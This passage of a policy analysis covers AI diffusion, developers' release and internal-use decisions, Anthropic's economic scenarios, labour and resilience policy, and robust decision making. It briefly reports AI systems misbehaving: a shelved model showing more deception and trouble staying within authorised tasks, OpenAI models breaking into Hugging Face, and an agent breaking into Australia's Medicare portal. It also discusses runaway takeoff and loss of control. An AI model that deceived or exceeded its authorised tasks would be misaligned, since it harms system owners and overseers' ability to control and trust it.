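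Sarma and colleagues come closer to separating the speeds by distinguishing technical capability, operational deployment and the transformation of society. Internal use falls between capability and deployment in the ordinary sense, because the developer is already using the model but no customer has it.

The speeds also affect one another, because internal research and paying customers compete for the same chips. Dean expects the leading company to devote a shrinking share of its compute to customers. A developer that sped up its own research this way could slow diffusion, at least until it obtained more chips or reduced the compute needed to run its models.

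### Release as a choice

On 28 September 2026 OpenAI confirmed that it would not release its newest model, GPT-6.1 Astra, because it "didn't quite meet the bar" for safety (Ray, 2026, *OpenAI Shelves Newest AI Model After It 'Didn’t Quite Meet the Bar'*). OpenAI had planned to release it in October. The model fell short in alignment tests, according to Reuters' *OpenAI shelves new AI model after internal safety tests* (2026), and the *Wall Street Journal* had reported more deception and more trouble staying within authorised tasks. The decision went against the usual assumption that developers release the models they finish, although customers waited only weeks longer for a new model because GPT-6.2 Astra came out in November.

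Anthropic gives some users more access to a model than others. Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which it launched on 9 November, are the same underlying model. Anyone can use Fable, which has strong safeguards in cybersecurity and biology, while organisations in cybersecurity or biomedical research have to apply for Mythos. TechSpot reported that the company had divided the previous version in the same way. A scenario that gives each model one release date cannot represent this arrangement, in which a bank can use the model to write software months or years before it can use it to test its own defences.

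Developers can slow internal use too. After OpenAI's models broke into Hugging Face in July, OpenAI paused some frontier training for two weeks while it strengthened the isolation and monitoring of its training systems. It held back some larger reinforcement-learning runs for longer and restarted a large one on 28 August. *OpenAI's Astra model delay spotlights AI scaling risks* (Axios, 2026) suggested this might be the first time a leading developer had publicly slowed a model specifically over cyber concerns.

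These decisions were voluntary, although the US government had forced Anthropic to withdraw two models in June. Such decisions make public releases a poor guide to what a developer can do. A few months without a release might mean that progress has slowed, a model has failed a test, or the company is keeping its best model for its own work.

### How much work AI does

The most direct figures on diffusion come from the Census Bureau. *Economic Scenarios for Transformative AI* (Korinek, Jones and colleagues, 2026) reports that 18 per cent of firms used AI in late 2025, or 32 per cent when larger employers are given more weight. In 23 per cent of firms, workers used generative AI in their work. This is more than 18 per cent, possibly because some employees use AI in firms that do not consider themselves users.

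All three figures overstate how much work AI does, because a firm that summarises one document a week with AI counts as a user. Korinek and colleagues estimate that AI could affect about 14 per cent of the economy's tasks in mid-2026, and that people used it about 10 per cent of the times those tasks came up. Multiplying the two gives about 1.4 per cent of all work. The 14 per cent comes from records of how people use Claude, and the 10 per cent is a judgement informed by the Census surveys.

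Revenue suggests faster diffusion. In a 2026 discussion on his blog, Second Thoughts, Steve Newman put the combined annualised revenue of OpenAI and Anthropic at about $60 billion. Lifland argued there that such revenue growth should count for much more than anecdotes about firms struggling to integrate AI. Newman agreed that the figure was extraordinarily high for such a new technology, but thought it was very low for models that score so well on tests.

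Both can be right, since a technology can spread unusually fast and still leave most of its potential unused. Revenue is also an imperfect guide because it measures what customers spend, not whether they have reorganised their work, and it excludes internal use, which nobody pays for.

### Two tests of real work

Newman's argument depends on whether models are as useful as their test scores suggest. *Remote Labor Index* (Mazeika and colleagues, 2025) tests this by giving AI agents real freelance projects that clients had paid for and counting how often evaluators judge the result at least as good as a human professional's. In October 2025 the best agent met this standard on 2.5 per cent of projects. By November 2026 Claude Fable 5.2 met it on 41.3 per cent, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026).

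The same results give about 21 per cent for both Claude Opus 5.5 and OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, so a client's choice of model matters a great deal. The index also gives no credit for a project that is nearly good enough. Some of the remaining 59 per cent may need an hour's correction and others may be useless, and a client would save very different amounts in the two cases.

Epoch AI's test from the same month looks much less favourable to AI. Its researchers took tasks from their own work, gave them to six recent models and graded the results by hand against the standard they expect of employees. No model met that standard on any task. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged 65 per cent and Fable 5.2 averaged 82 per cent, although the two models roughly tie on Epoch AI's benchmark index. Two Claude models did reach a contractor's level at analysing a data centre.

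The tests measure different kinds of work. A freelance client usually specifies what to deliver, whereas Epoch AI's staff have to decide which findings matter, which the models struggled to do. The models also reused existing ideas, relied on first attempts and preferred their own output to better human work. An assistant that scores 82 per cent can save an employer a lot of time but still needs a competent supervisor, so the employer cannot simply remove the job. Both tests show how much work a firm could hand over if it wanted to, but they do not measure diffusion.

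METR's 2025 trial, which people still cite as evidence that AI does not help, found that experienced software developers took 19 per cent longer on tasks when they could use AI. The result was a useful warning, because the developers believed AI had made them faster, but the trial tested models from early 2025. METR's later study found a speed-up of up to 20 per cent, which METR considered an underestimate. By November, METR was attributing most of a near-doubling in Anthropic's pace of progress to AI.

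### Jobs so far

Call centres are among the first places where one would expect AI to replace workers. Worldwide employment in them is 5.3 per cent below its December 2023 peak, according to Revelio Labs' *After a Decade of Growth, Global Call Center Employment Is Shrinking* (2026). The decline began in rich countries and coincided with the rise of AI chatbots. In the middle-income countries Revelio Labs studied, half of the workers who leave call centres find other jobs in customer service, sales or offices, usually for less pay.

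The fall is slow, at just under 2 per cent a year, and has not happened everywhere. The Philippine industry association counted about 60,000 additional workers in its contact centres and business-process firms in 2025, according to *The Straits Times* (*AI was supposed to kill this industry. So why is it still growing?*, 2026). Work may be moving there from richer countries even as AI reduces the total.

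Anthropic also points to evidence that employment has grown more slowly for entry-level workers in the occupations most exposed to AI. This slowdown might not show up in unemployment figures, because firms can stop hiring graduates without dismissing anyone. American workers' share of national income fell to a record low of 53 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, according to Axios' *New research sketches out how AI might reshape the economy* (2026). But it had been falling for years, so AI cannot be the whole explanation.

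Korinek and colleagues note that small effects on jobs could mean either that AI has little effect on the economy or that a very large effect has barely begun.

### Anthropic's economic scenarios

Their model is designed to show what would have to be true for each story. A simplified version needs only one multiplication:

gain in productivity = share of tasks affected × share of those tasks done with AI × gain on each

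If AI can help with half of all tasks, people use it 40 per cent of the time when it can help, and it adds 30 per cent to productivity each time, the overall gain is 0.5 × 0.4 × 0.3 = 0.06, or 6 per cent. Halving adoption to 20 per cent halves the gain to 3 per cent. AI would then have to help with every task in the economy, instead of half of them, to restore the original gain.

The full model applies the gains to work that people do. Labour receives about 60 per cent of income, so the model also multiplies by 0.6, which reduces the 6 per cent to 3.6 per cent. It then accounts for effects on investment and wages, and for the time people need to change occupations. Korinek and colleagues use the model to compare three scenarios for the United States in 2030.

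| | Modest | Substantial | Extreme |
|---|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks AI affects | 20% | 30% | 50% |
| Share of those done with AI | 20% | 40% | 60% |
| Productivity gain on each | 35% | 57% | 123% |
| Share of AI use that replaces a worker | 50% | 75% | 90% |
| New human tasks for each one automated | 0.5 | 0.25 | 0 |
| GDP compared with no AI | +1.6% | +8.3% | +32.4% |
| Unemployment, all workers | 3.9% | 4.6% | 11.9% |
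| Unemployment, knowledge workers | 2.9% | 4.5% | 17.9% |
| Labour's share of income | 59.4% | 56.1% | 45.2% |

In Anthropic's survey of 10,980 American adults, the typical result was close to the substantial scenario, though the answers varied widely. About 30 per cent of respondents expected AI to save no time even on a task suited to it.

Korinek and colleagues' formula has three inputs, which they do not rank by importance. The inputs can be compared by starting from the substantial scenario, where the approximate productivity gain is 3.2 per cent, and changing one at a time to its modest or extreme value.

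| Input changed | Gain at the modest value | Gain at the extreme value |
|---|---|---|
| Share of tasks affected | 2.2% | 5.4% |
| Share done with AI | 1.6% | 4.9% |
| Gain on each task | 2.2% | 5.8% |

Of the three inputs, adoption has the widest proportional range, with a highest value three times its lowest. Slow adoption would limit the gain more than a low value for either other input, but larger gains on each task would increase it the most. Michigan Public's *A new Anthropic model seeks to test how AI could impact* (2026) quotes Anton Korinek on the extreme case of slow adoption, in which AI that "can do amazing things but nobody uses it" has no economic impact.

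The three main scenarios in Anthropic's *What will our economic future look like?* raise capability and adoption together, as GO-Science's do, although users of its online tool can set them separately. Jack Clark, an Anthropic co-founder, told NPR that he expects very fast technical progress and more difficult diffusion, a combination that none of the three scenarios depicts. With the extreme scenario's technology and the modest scenario's adoption, productivity would rise by about 4.8 per cent, a third of the extreme scenario's 14.4 per cent.

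### What the economic model holds fixed

Two assumptions that stay the same in all three scenarios have large effects on workers. One is how easily the economy can add capital, such as data centres. When Korinek and colleagues made capital scarcer in the extreme scenario, the average wage was 9.2 per cent lower than it would have been without AI, instead of 9.7 per cent higher. When they made capital unlimited at the existing rate of return, the average wage was 30.1 per cent higher than without AI.

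The other assumption is how quickly pay adjusts. If knowledge workers' wages could fall freely, their unemployment rate in the extreme scenario would be 2.6 per cent, but their pay would be 42 per cent lower than without AI. If wages barely moved, their unemployment rate would reach 24 per cent. Korinek and colleagues state both assumptions and test them, but the tests appear near the end of a technical paper. A reader who compared only the three headline scenarios would not learn how much the results depend on these assumptions.

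The model also leaves out some ways events could get worse. Fortune (2026) points out that the model calculates output without accounting for whether anyone can afford to buy it. People who lost their jobs would spend less, which could put others out of work. The model excludes recessions, catastrophes and advances in robotics as well.

The model does not represent developers' internal use of AI separately. In the extreme scenario, AI's direct contribution to research raises the stock of ideas by only 0.6 per cent by 2030, partly because physical tasks hold research back. If AI systems did build much better ones, the model could include the effect only through the gain it assumes on each task. Korinek and colleagues call their estimate of the research effect a likely lower bound, and more than one outside reviewer thought it too low. The model can be used to estimate the effects of a given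 speed of diffusion, but not how soon a developer's feedback loop would produce something dangerous.

### Could AI arrange its own adoption?

A firm that wants to use computers has to hire technicians, buy specialist software, protect its data and train its staff. In Astral Codex Ten's *My AI Opinions*, Scott Alexander argues that sufficiently capable AI could do all of this itself. The day after the firm signed a contract, the AI would start connecting itself to the firm's systems. If so, many obstacles that slowed earlier technologies would shrink as AI improved, and the history of electricity would be a poor guide to how fast AI is put to use.

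Alexander still expects adoption to take some time. He defines the diffusion gap as the time between when AI could do 90 per cent of knowledge-work jobs and when it does half of them. He gives a 25 per cent chance that the gap lasts less than three years and a 50 per cent chance that it lasts less than ten. Personal computers took about 20 years to spread after they became invaluable for most jobs, and AI has spread faster so far. He considers regulation the strongest reason to expect a long gap, but notes that regulation delayed Waymo's self-driving cars by only about five years.

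Epoch AI's findings suggest another reason for delay. An AI that manages its own introduction has to detect when its work is worse than what it replaces, and the models Epoch AI tested preferred their own output to better human work. A more capable model might overcome this weakness, but it would still lack years of patient records showing that hospitals can trust it. A manager who is legally responsible for mistakes may want that evidence even if the software can install itself well.

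AI could also leave much physical work untouched. Anthropic gives the example of a nurse who might let AI chart vital signs and order supplies but would still have to bathe patients. Such work limits growth in the economic model, where knowledge work accounts for about 37 per cent of costs and firms cannot easily substitute one kind of task for another. If AI did all knowledge work at no cost and every firm used it, productivity would rise to about 1 ÷ 0.626<sup>2</sup>, or 2.6 times its former level, with wages and the return on capital held constant. That would transform the economy, but further growth would need robots or some other way to speed up the remaining work.

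Alexander's other estimates show why this dispute does not settle how dangerous AI is. His median estimate is that AI clearly smarter than the top human geniuses will come four years after AI that could do most knowledge work, while his median diffusion gap is ten years. So in most of the futures he considers likely, superhuman AI exists before ordinary firms have finished adopting its predecessors.

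### Testing before public release

Outside testing before release works well when developers release models soon after finishing them. Few people have used the model by the time testers examine it, and the tests can keep a dangerous product from millions of customers. This testing is less valuable the longer developers use models internally before releasing them. The OpenAI agent that broke into Australia's Medicare portal was in internal use, so a rule about public release would not have applied to it.

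Testing the public version also misses what approved users and staff can do with the model. Anthropic's safeguards block some requests to Fable that Mythos will answer, although both run on the same underlying model. Testers need the least restricted version that anyone uses, including the developer's employees. When a developer shelves a model, as OpenAI did with GPT-6.1 Astra, a release rule stops applying to it, even if the company keeps using it for research.

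The SAFE AI Act draft would close this gap by requiring tests before internal deployment. OpenAI already applies some of its safeguards to internal development as well as release. If internal use turned out to matter little, the requirement would cause some delay and some testing of models that never reach customers. If internal use mattered as much as AI 2027 suggests, tests done only at release could come after the most important decisions.

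### Labour policy that waits for job losses

Sarma and colleagues advise governments to adjust workforce policy in response to observed changes in the labour market. That suits a decline like the one in call centres, where officials have had almost three years to watch employment fall by about 5 per cent. In Anthropic's extreme scenario, employment in knowledge work falls 21.5 per cent in three and a half years, more than three times as fast on average, and most of the fall comes after 2027.

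The delay between the first clear figures on job losses and the first payments matters more if losses accelerate. Suppose a government needs 18 months after those figures appear to pass a law and set up a programme. If job losses double every six months, they will be eight times as high when help arrives as when they first became clear. If they instead accumulate steadily and become clear after a year, they will be two and a half times as high.

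A legislature could pass the law in advance and have payments start automatically when conditions reach a set level. The programme would then cost little in the modest scenario. But the choice of trigger depends on the assumption about wages. If pay fell quickly, a trigger based on unemployment might never start the payments, even as knowledge workers lost two-fifths of the income they would otherwise have earned. A measure of pay in exposed occupations would detect the loss, and one of graduate hiring might give an earlier warning.

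Governments also cannot assume that growth will pay for the programme. In the extreme scenario, a transfer of about 9 per cent of GDP would keep knowledge workers' income at the level it would have reached without AI and leave everyone else more than 20 per cent better off. Clark accordingly told NPR that policymakers should "get ready to spend". Korinek and colleagues describe a worse case, in which AI improves only as much as in the substantial scenario but replaces workers as readily as in the extreme one, and capital is scarce. GDP is then 7.2 per cent higher, and compensating knowledge workers would take 84 per cent of the gain, so less capable AI could create a harder political problem than the AI in the extreme scenario.

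If AI is adopted slowly, retraining has time to work, and a large permanent income programme introduced too early would use money that other policies need. But if adoption is fast, people who retrain for another office job may be preparing for work that AI is about to do.

### Defenders need to adopt AI too

Measures that make society more resilient are worth having however fast AI advances, but they protect people only once someone puts them into practice. Attackers can try a new model the day they get it, while a hospital may take a year to install a security patch.

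Suppose defenders get a model three months before everyone else, attackers need one month after its general release to learn to use it, and hospitals need 12 months from when defenders get it to find and repair the flaws it exposes. The hospitals are then vulnerable for 12 − 3 − 1 = 8 months. Doubling the defenders' head start to six months would cut this to five. Halving the time hospitals need to find and repair the flaws would cut it to two. The numbers are invented, but the example shows why restricting a model achieves little when defenders are slow.

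Anthropic had given about 200 organisations in more than 15 countries restricted access to its model by early June 2026, according to eWeek. These organisations can protect many others by repairing widely used software, but a small hospital with unusual or outdated systems might benefit very little. Governments could pay for shared security teams to install repairs for such hospitals, so that each hospital does not have to adopt AI on its own.

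Faster adoption of AI would help defenders, but it would also give AI control of more systems that could fail or be attacked. A hospital that let an AI agent install its own security updates would fix vulnerabilities sooner, but it would also need a way to stop the agent if it went wrong. If adoption stayed slow, fewer hospitals would face that risk, but subsidies and technical help would matter more.

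### Figures to watch

Anthropic's economists told Axios that the next year or two could show which of their scenarios is unfolding. The scenarios will differ little at first. Their adoption curves all start at 10 per cent in mid-2026 and reach about 14, 19 and 25 per cent at the beginning of 2028. A survey that asks only whether a firm uses AI could not tell the scenarios apart. The Census Bureau would have to ask how often workers use AI on the tasks it is suited to, and whether it helps them or does the work alone.

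Freelance work is one place to measure AI capability and adoption separately. If scores on the Remote Labor Index rise while clients keep paying people for the same kinds of projects, something other than quality is holding adoption back. If payments fall soon after scores rise, clients are adopting AI about as fast as it improves, at least in a market with few regulations and no long employment contracts.

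An experiment could test whether AI removes obstacles to its own adoption. Researchers could offer the same AI system to a few hundred similar firms, randomly assigning some an AI agent to install it and train the staff, and the others ordinary technical support. A year later, they would compare how many firms in each group still used the system for important work. If the agent made a large difference in offices but not in clinics or factories, Alexander would be right about the cost of integration, and the remaining limits would be regulation and physical work.

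The most useful measure of resilience is how long the slowest tenth of hospitals, water companies and power stations take to repair a serious flaw after it is discovered. The average repair time could fall while these stayed exposed. Governments can collect this figure now, without knowing when the next model will arrive, and compare it with the head start that developers give defenders.

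## Which recommendations survive when several assumptions fail

Slow adoption of AI could undermine all four assumptions. Developers pay for chips partly with revenue from customers, so weak sales would slow the growth of compute. That would help followers stay close to the leaders, leaving governments with more frontier developers to supervise. A policy that would work if any one assumption failed may not work if several fail together.

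### How one failure leads to another

Leading developers can keep multiplying their spending on compute only while revenue grows fast enough to justify it, as Fogelson, Brown and colleagues point out in *Two AI Metrics Diverged* (2026). If revenue fell short, their compute advantage over developers on small budgets could shrink.

Followers would then catch up in some abilities but not necessarily in others. In *Meek Models Shall Inherit the Earth*, Gundlach, Lynch and Thompson (2025) argued that the returns to extra compute diminish so sharply that cheap models eventually approach the best ones. The later paper, which they wrote with Fogelson and Brown, narrows the claim. Cheap models eventually catch up on any measure that has a maximum, such as a test score, but often not on those without one.

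Suppose the leader's model gets 1 per cent of steps wrong and the follower's gets 4 per cent wrong. Their success rates on a single step differ by only three percentage points, but the leader's model has an even chance of finishing a task of 69 steps (0.99<sup>69</sup> is about 0.5), while the follower's has an even chance of finishing one of only 17. If both cut their errors tenfold, the gap in success rates shrinks to 0.3 points, yet the leader's model can still do tasks about four times as long. Followers' models would come to pose any danger that requires only a fixed level of ability, such as guiding a novice through a difficult step in making a weapon, but the leader could keep an advantage that depends on doing longer tasks than its rivals.

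Some data fit this account. *Strategic Competition and Convergence in LLM Leaderboards* (2026) reports that developers improve most in the abilities where they lag. Diminishing returns could explain the pattern, but the data cannot rule out other causes.

When more developers reach the frontier, a regulator needs more of them to comply, or has to enforce its rules through the chips. Closely matched rivals also leave less time to respond to cheating. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026), a paper by an economist, models a pause between two countries in which a follower six months behind secretly keeps working. The follower needs 12 months to catch up with the paused leader, because most of its early progress comes from copying and it has less left to copy as it gets closer. If it had as much compute as the leader, it would need only 4.4 months, and deterring it would take about 2.7 times as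 much monitoring.

Fast adoption could also limit further adoption. If AI visibly destroyed jobs, angry voters might block the data centres that developers need. Sarma and colleagues warn that neglecting the labour market could erode political support for American leadership in AI. So far, there is little evidence that job losses lead to this kind of opposition. In the local votes of November 2026, opponents of data centres complained about bills, water and pollution, not jobs.

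### Four assumptions at 80 per cent each

Suppose each of the four assumptions has an 80 per cent chance of holding. If they are independent, the chance that all four hold is 0.8<sup>4</sup>, or about 41 per cent. If they are dependent, that chance could be anywhere from 20 to 80 per cent, even with each assumption still at 80 per cent.

| Pattern of failure | All four hold | Exactly one fails | Two or more fail |
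|---|---|---|---|
| Independent | 41% | 41% | 18% |
| All four fail together or not at all | 80% | 0% | 20% |
| Failures come only in pairs | 60% | 0% | 40% |
| Never more than one failure | 20% | 80% | 0% |

The chain from weak sales to weak enforcement makes the assumptions more likely to fail together. A backlash against job losses would have the opposite effect in one respect, because it would restrain compute just when fast adoption was paying for more of it. Nobody has measured either effect well enough to choose a row of the table.

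For a policy that needs only one of two assumptions to hold, the chance that both fail matters most. If, for example, the assumptions are that few developers reach the frontier and that governments enforce their rules, and each has an independent 20 per cent chance of failing, both fail 4 per cent of the time. If having many developers raised the chance of failed enforcement to 50 per cent, both would fail 10 per cent of the time, even if the overall chance of failed enforcement were still 20 per cent.

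### The recommendations compared

In this table, advice "holds" if it is still worth following, "weakens" if it does less good, and "reverses" if it does more harm than good. Each cell covers one assumption failing in the direction that matters most, with the other three correct. The entries are judgements, and some would change with the details of a law.

| Recommendation | Compute growth | Number of leaders | State capacity | Speed of use |
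|---|---|---|---|---|
| Compute thresholds | Algorithms outpace chips: weakens | Many: weakens | Weak: weakens | Slow or fast: holds |
| Export controls | Slower: may reverse, as rivals have time to build their own chips | One far ahead: may reverse, by adding to its power | Weak: weakens, through smuggling | Slow or fast: holds |
| Approval before release | Slower or faster: holds | Many: weakens, especially abroad | Abusive: reverses | Long internal use: weakens |
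| Outside testing | Slower or faster: holds | Many: weakens, with too few testers | Weak: holds if developers cooperate | Long internal use: weakens unless testers work inside |
| Agreements between developers | Slower: holds | Many: weakens | Weak: weakens, with no law behind them | Fast: weakens, as pausing costs more |
| International treaties | Faster: weakens, as cheats catch up sooner | Many: weakens | Weak: may reverse if the treaty collapses | Fast: weakens, as restraint costs more |
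| National project | Slower: weakens, as rivals catch up | One far ahead: reverses | Weak or abusive: reverses | Slow: weakens, as the army cannot use its lead |
| Resilience measures | Slower or faster: holds | Many: holds and matters more | Weak: weakens | Slow: weakens, as repairs come late |
| Labour-market policy | Slower: holds, with more time to prepare | One or many: holds | Weak: weakens, as help comes late | Fast: retraining weakens, income support holds |

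The recommendations depend most on the assumption of state capacity. When governments are weak, only outside testing holds, and only if developers let the testers in. A national project is the most fragile recommendation, because it reverses in two of the four columns and holds in none. Resilience and labour-market policy don't reverse in any column, though both need officials who can deliver them.

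### Advice that can backfire

A treaty that lets compute grow becomes harder to enforce every month, even if nobody cheats. In Gan's example, a secret project would need 12 months to reach the paused frontier at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after one year and 5.7 after two. Deterring it takes a minimum rate of monitoring:

detections needed per month = temptation to cheat ÷ months available to respond

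Under Gan's assumed payoffs, the temptation is 0.383, so deterrence initially requires 0.032 detections a month. Each country's gain from the deal covers the cost of at most 0.056 detections a month. The deal therefore works only while the response time is at least 0.383 ÷ 0.056, or about 6.9 months, and the response time falls to that limit in month 19. Halving the cost of monitoring would keep the deal workable until month 32, while doubling it would make the deal unworkable from the start.

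The pause in AI 2040 lasts five years. Gan says that no evidence guides some of the payoffs, so month 19 is not a forecast. The finding that inspectors have to get faster or cheaper if compute keeps growing is more reliable than the date.

*Plan A's problem with dry tinder*, by Tom Davidson, estimates what a collapse would mean. It was published by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI. Under AI 2040's plan, compute grows about 100-fold by 2033 and another 100-fold by 2040. If each tenfold increase made runaway progress five times as fast, a takeoff that would have lasted a year without that growth would last two weeks in 2033 and less than a day in 2040. Larsen estimates that each tenfold increase would make progress about six times as fast, with an 80 per cent interval of 3.5 to eight. Across that interval, the 2033 takeoff would last between six days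 and a month.

Whether the treaty would then have been a mistake depends on how likely disaster was without it. If disaster was almost certain, a faster disaster adds little harm. But if a shortage of chips would have prevented runaway progress, the extra compute could create the danger the treaty was meant to avoid. Davidson leans towards stopping the growth of hardware and letting algorithms improve slowly, partly because it is easier to build data centres later than to destroy existing ones. The drawbacks are that algorithms leak to secret projects more easily than chips do, and that the resulting models may be harder to understand.

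Domestic rules can backfire too. Gan tests two kinds of rule that the AI Futures Project has proposed for American companies: a monthly cap on risk and a delay before they use new models for research. Both reduce the risk from the leading country's own AI, but they increase the risk to the world if the follower keeps racing. They slow the leader late in the takeoff, which can let the follower catch up when AI is already very capable. Rules that reserve compute for customers or safety research spread the delay more evenly.

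### Slow compute growth with many developers

In CFG's Plateau scenario, larger models disappoint, investors lose interest, and smaller developers catch up. In 2027 the leading company gambles on a training run with five times the compute of any public model.

In one ending, the gamble fails and AI becomes a cheap, familiar tool. Cybercrime rises, but large organisations have already adopted AI-assisted defences. In the other, the new model is a breakthrough, and within four months a rival releases an open-weight model that matches it. Outsiders soon remove the open-weight model's protections, and ransomware disrupts shops, transport companies and local governments. The United States, the EU and China then ban the open publication of models trained with more than 10<sup>26</sup> operations.

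The ban comes after the damage, and even an earlier ban would have missed any model trained with as little compute as most of Anthropic's models in 2026.

Slow growth at the frontier may not postpone the danger from small developers. Suppose a dangerous ability takes 100 times the effective compute that a small developer can afford, and better chips and algorithms make its budget go four times as far each year. The developer reaches that ability in about 3.3 years (ln 100 ÷ ln 4), even if the leading developers stop increasing their spending. A war that destroyed chip factories would delay this, but a collapse in the leading developers' share prices might not.

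Governments in this world should put most of their effort into resilience. Merging the leading companies into a national project would be very expensive and would produce only a short lead. Outside testing would still give useful warning of what will soon be widely available, but a pause among the leaders would achieve little while dozens of others continued.

### Fast automated research with weak states

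*Governing rapid technological change* (2025) surveyed specialists in European AI policy and found that most expected AI to outpace governments' capacity to regulate it within a decade.

The effects of fast research and slow government multiply. If a law takes 18 months to put into effect, 18 months of progress happen before it applies. If research runs twice as fast, that becomes three years of progress at the old pace, and if a weak agency also takes twice as long as planned, it becomes six years.

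Most of the recommendations do badly when several assumptions fail, because they work only if officials can act within months. Even income support may arrive after the worst job losses.

The measures most likely to work when several assumptions fail are those that rely on other organizations' capacity or need very few officials, such as evaluators inside the companies, safety conditions in cloud contracts and a temporary power to halt a model.

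The pilot by Mengesha and colleagues suggests that a government with little capacity might begin with containment. They compared the demands of existential crises with those of lesser global catastrophes and found that the difference was in the ability to contain compute, models, deployed systems and infrastructure. That is a short list to prepare, although some loss-of-control scenarios required nearly everything the team rated.

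A government that cannot control the pace of AI may still be able to limit the consequences. In *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, Frelinger and Mueller (2026) argue that the United States should prioritise avoiding strategic disaster, whatever course AI takes, instead of trying to win the AI race or restrict its pace. Officials would need less foresight for this than for a treaty, but they would still have to recognise a disaster in time to avoid it.

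### How RAND sorts policies

In their April 2026 RAND report, Sarma and colleagues divide policies by how much they depend on when transformative AI arrives. They use "robust" for investments in a government's ability to understand and respond: technical experts, the means to evaluate AI systems, ways to track trends, and forums for international coordination. They expect these investments to be useful whether transformative AI arrives in 2030 or 2050, and even if it comes from a method quite unlike today's.

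Other policies make sense only on a particular timeline. Strict near-term safety requirements depend on AI arriving soon, while a wait-and-see approach to jobs depends on it not arriving soon. Sarma and colleagues accept such policies as long as officials state the timeline they are assuming and review that assumption.

They then match each area of policy to its own kind of evidence:

- Security policy should follow demonstrated capability. A model that can help to design a pathogen is a concern as soon as it exists, so evaluators need access before deployment, and officials should plan for the shorter of the plausible timelines.
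- Support for research, infrastructure and training should continue whatever the forecasts say, because stopping and restarting is expensive.
- Labour policy should follow observed effects such as lost jobs and falling wages. Governments still have to build the system for delivering help years in advance.

Sarma and colleagues warn against letting these indicators trigger a response automatically. AI has already passed professional exams and other milestones that would once have seemed remarkable, but no single one changed policy dramatically. People disagree about what crossing a threshold means, and the right response depends on circumstances that nobody can fully foresee.

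That caution may lead a government to act too late even when it learns of a danger in time, if every warning starts a new debate. *Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* describes the related mistake of holding policy to such a high standard of evidence that nothing happens. For security, a sensible compromise would be an automatic but temporary step, such as a two-week delay and an urgent review, after which officials would be free to decide what to do next.

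### Are robust policies strong enough?

A policy that suits every future may be too weak for the worst one. In *What if the timelines are correct?*, Anthropic co-founder Clark (2025) asked whether the "no regret" measures he had been advocating would be enough if powerful AI arrived in late 2026 or 2027, and answered "almost certainly not". Those measures were outside evaluation, better monitoring of the economy, investment in chips and electricity, and stronger security at AI companies.

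Stronger measures were available, but he expected to regret them if AI came later. Extreme security would make life miserable for researchers and slow their work. Compulsory testing could provoke a backlash. Dramatic public warnings might leave people less willing to listen next time.

Sarma and colleagues also concede that many of the preparations they recommend may not be ready in time if the shortest credible timelines prove right. They conclude that governments should start at once, beginning with whatever they can finish quickly.

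An invented example shows when a robust policy is the wrong choice. The numbers stand for the net benefit of each policy.

| Policy | AI advances fast | AI advances slowly |
|---|---|---|
| Mild measures | 10 | 10 |
| Strong measures now | 60 | −15 |
| Prepare strong measures and start them on evidence | 40 | 5 |

Mild measures never do harm, but they have the highest expected benefit only if the chance of fast progress is below about 14 per cent. Preparing is best between 14 and 50 per cent, and acting at once is best above that. But if officials recognised fast progress so late that the benefit of preparing fell from 40 to 20, preparing would never beat both alternatives.

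The best reply to Clark's worry is to combine policies instead of looking for one that suits every date. Toby Ord argues in Forethought's *Broad Timelines* that planners should spread their efforts over many possible dates because experts disagree so much. His 80 per cent interval for transformative AI runs from three years to 100. He wants governments to give early arrival more weight than its probability alone would justify, because that is when they will be least prepared. He compares an official who picks a convenient date from the credible range to a mayor who ignores a 20 per cent chance that the local volcano will erupt next year.

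Ord also explains why some urgent measures work poorly over longer periods. By 2035 different companies might lead, and China would have spent 13 years under export controls that gave it a reason to build its own chip industry. Controls that provided a useful delay in a short race could leave the United States worse off in a long one. A government that adopts a measure because time is short should therefore set a date to review it.

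### Searching for the conditions of failure

Robust decision making, an older method from RAND, goes further than sorting policies into two groups. Analysts start with a plan, run a computer model of it under hundreds or thousands of different assumptions, and then look for what the failures have in common. *Making Good Decisions Without Predictions* (Lempert, Popper and colleagues, 2013) describes this as running the analysis backwards, because it begins with the decision instead of a forecast.

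A Southern California water agency's plan for the years to 2030 did not account for climate change. RAND tested the plan in 200 possible futures, and it cost far more than expected in about 120 of them. Three conditions explained the failures: at least 10 per cent less rain, less of that rain reaching underground supplies, and a larger effect of climate change on imported water than the agency expected. The plan performed very poorly only when all three occurred together, so a test that changed one condition at a time would have missed the problem.

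Reviewing the plan every five years, and correcting it if the gap between supply and demand grew too large, reduced the number of costly futures to about 30. The agency also chose to add some early investments, which reduced the number to 25. Its automatic trigger worked because people can measure a water shortage, which is far easier than agreeing on whether an AI is dangerous. A five-year review would also be much too slow for AI.

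The method can also expose a mistaken assumption about government. When Congress debated in 2007 whether to renew its support for terrorism insurance, two official bodies estimated that the programme would cost taxpayers money. They had assumed that, without it, Congress would pay nothing to uninsured victims of a large attack, and almost any other assumption about Congress would have changed their conclusion. RAND varied that assumption along with 16 others and found that the programme saved taxpayers money over a very wide range of conditions.

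A small version for AI can be worked out by hand. Each of the four assumptions can hold or fail, which gives 16 combinations. Suppose a pause among developers works if only a few of them lead or if a capable government makes it law. It then fails only in the four combinations with both many leading developers and a weak state. If each assumption has an 80 per cent chance of holding, as used earlier, the risk that the pause fails is 4 per cent if the two failures are independent and 10 per cent if having many developers makes enforcement much harder. The useful result is the pair of conditions to watch, because it doesn't depend on the percentages.

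Nobody appears to have published a full application of robust decision making to AI governance, with a simulation run thousands of times. Mengesha and colleagues come closest, applying its principles to government capabilities but using their own ratings instead of a simulation. If a larger panel of experts confirmed that their ranking of the capabilities stays much the same under most decision rules, a government could start building the top ones before agreeing on how likely each danger was or how much risk to accept.

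Gan's model identifies one condition under which a pause fails, a response time of less than 6.9 months, but it changes only a few inputs at a time. A fuller study could build partly on this model and vary compute growth, the number of rivals, the cost of monitoring and the speed of a government's response together to see which combinations make the agreement fail.
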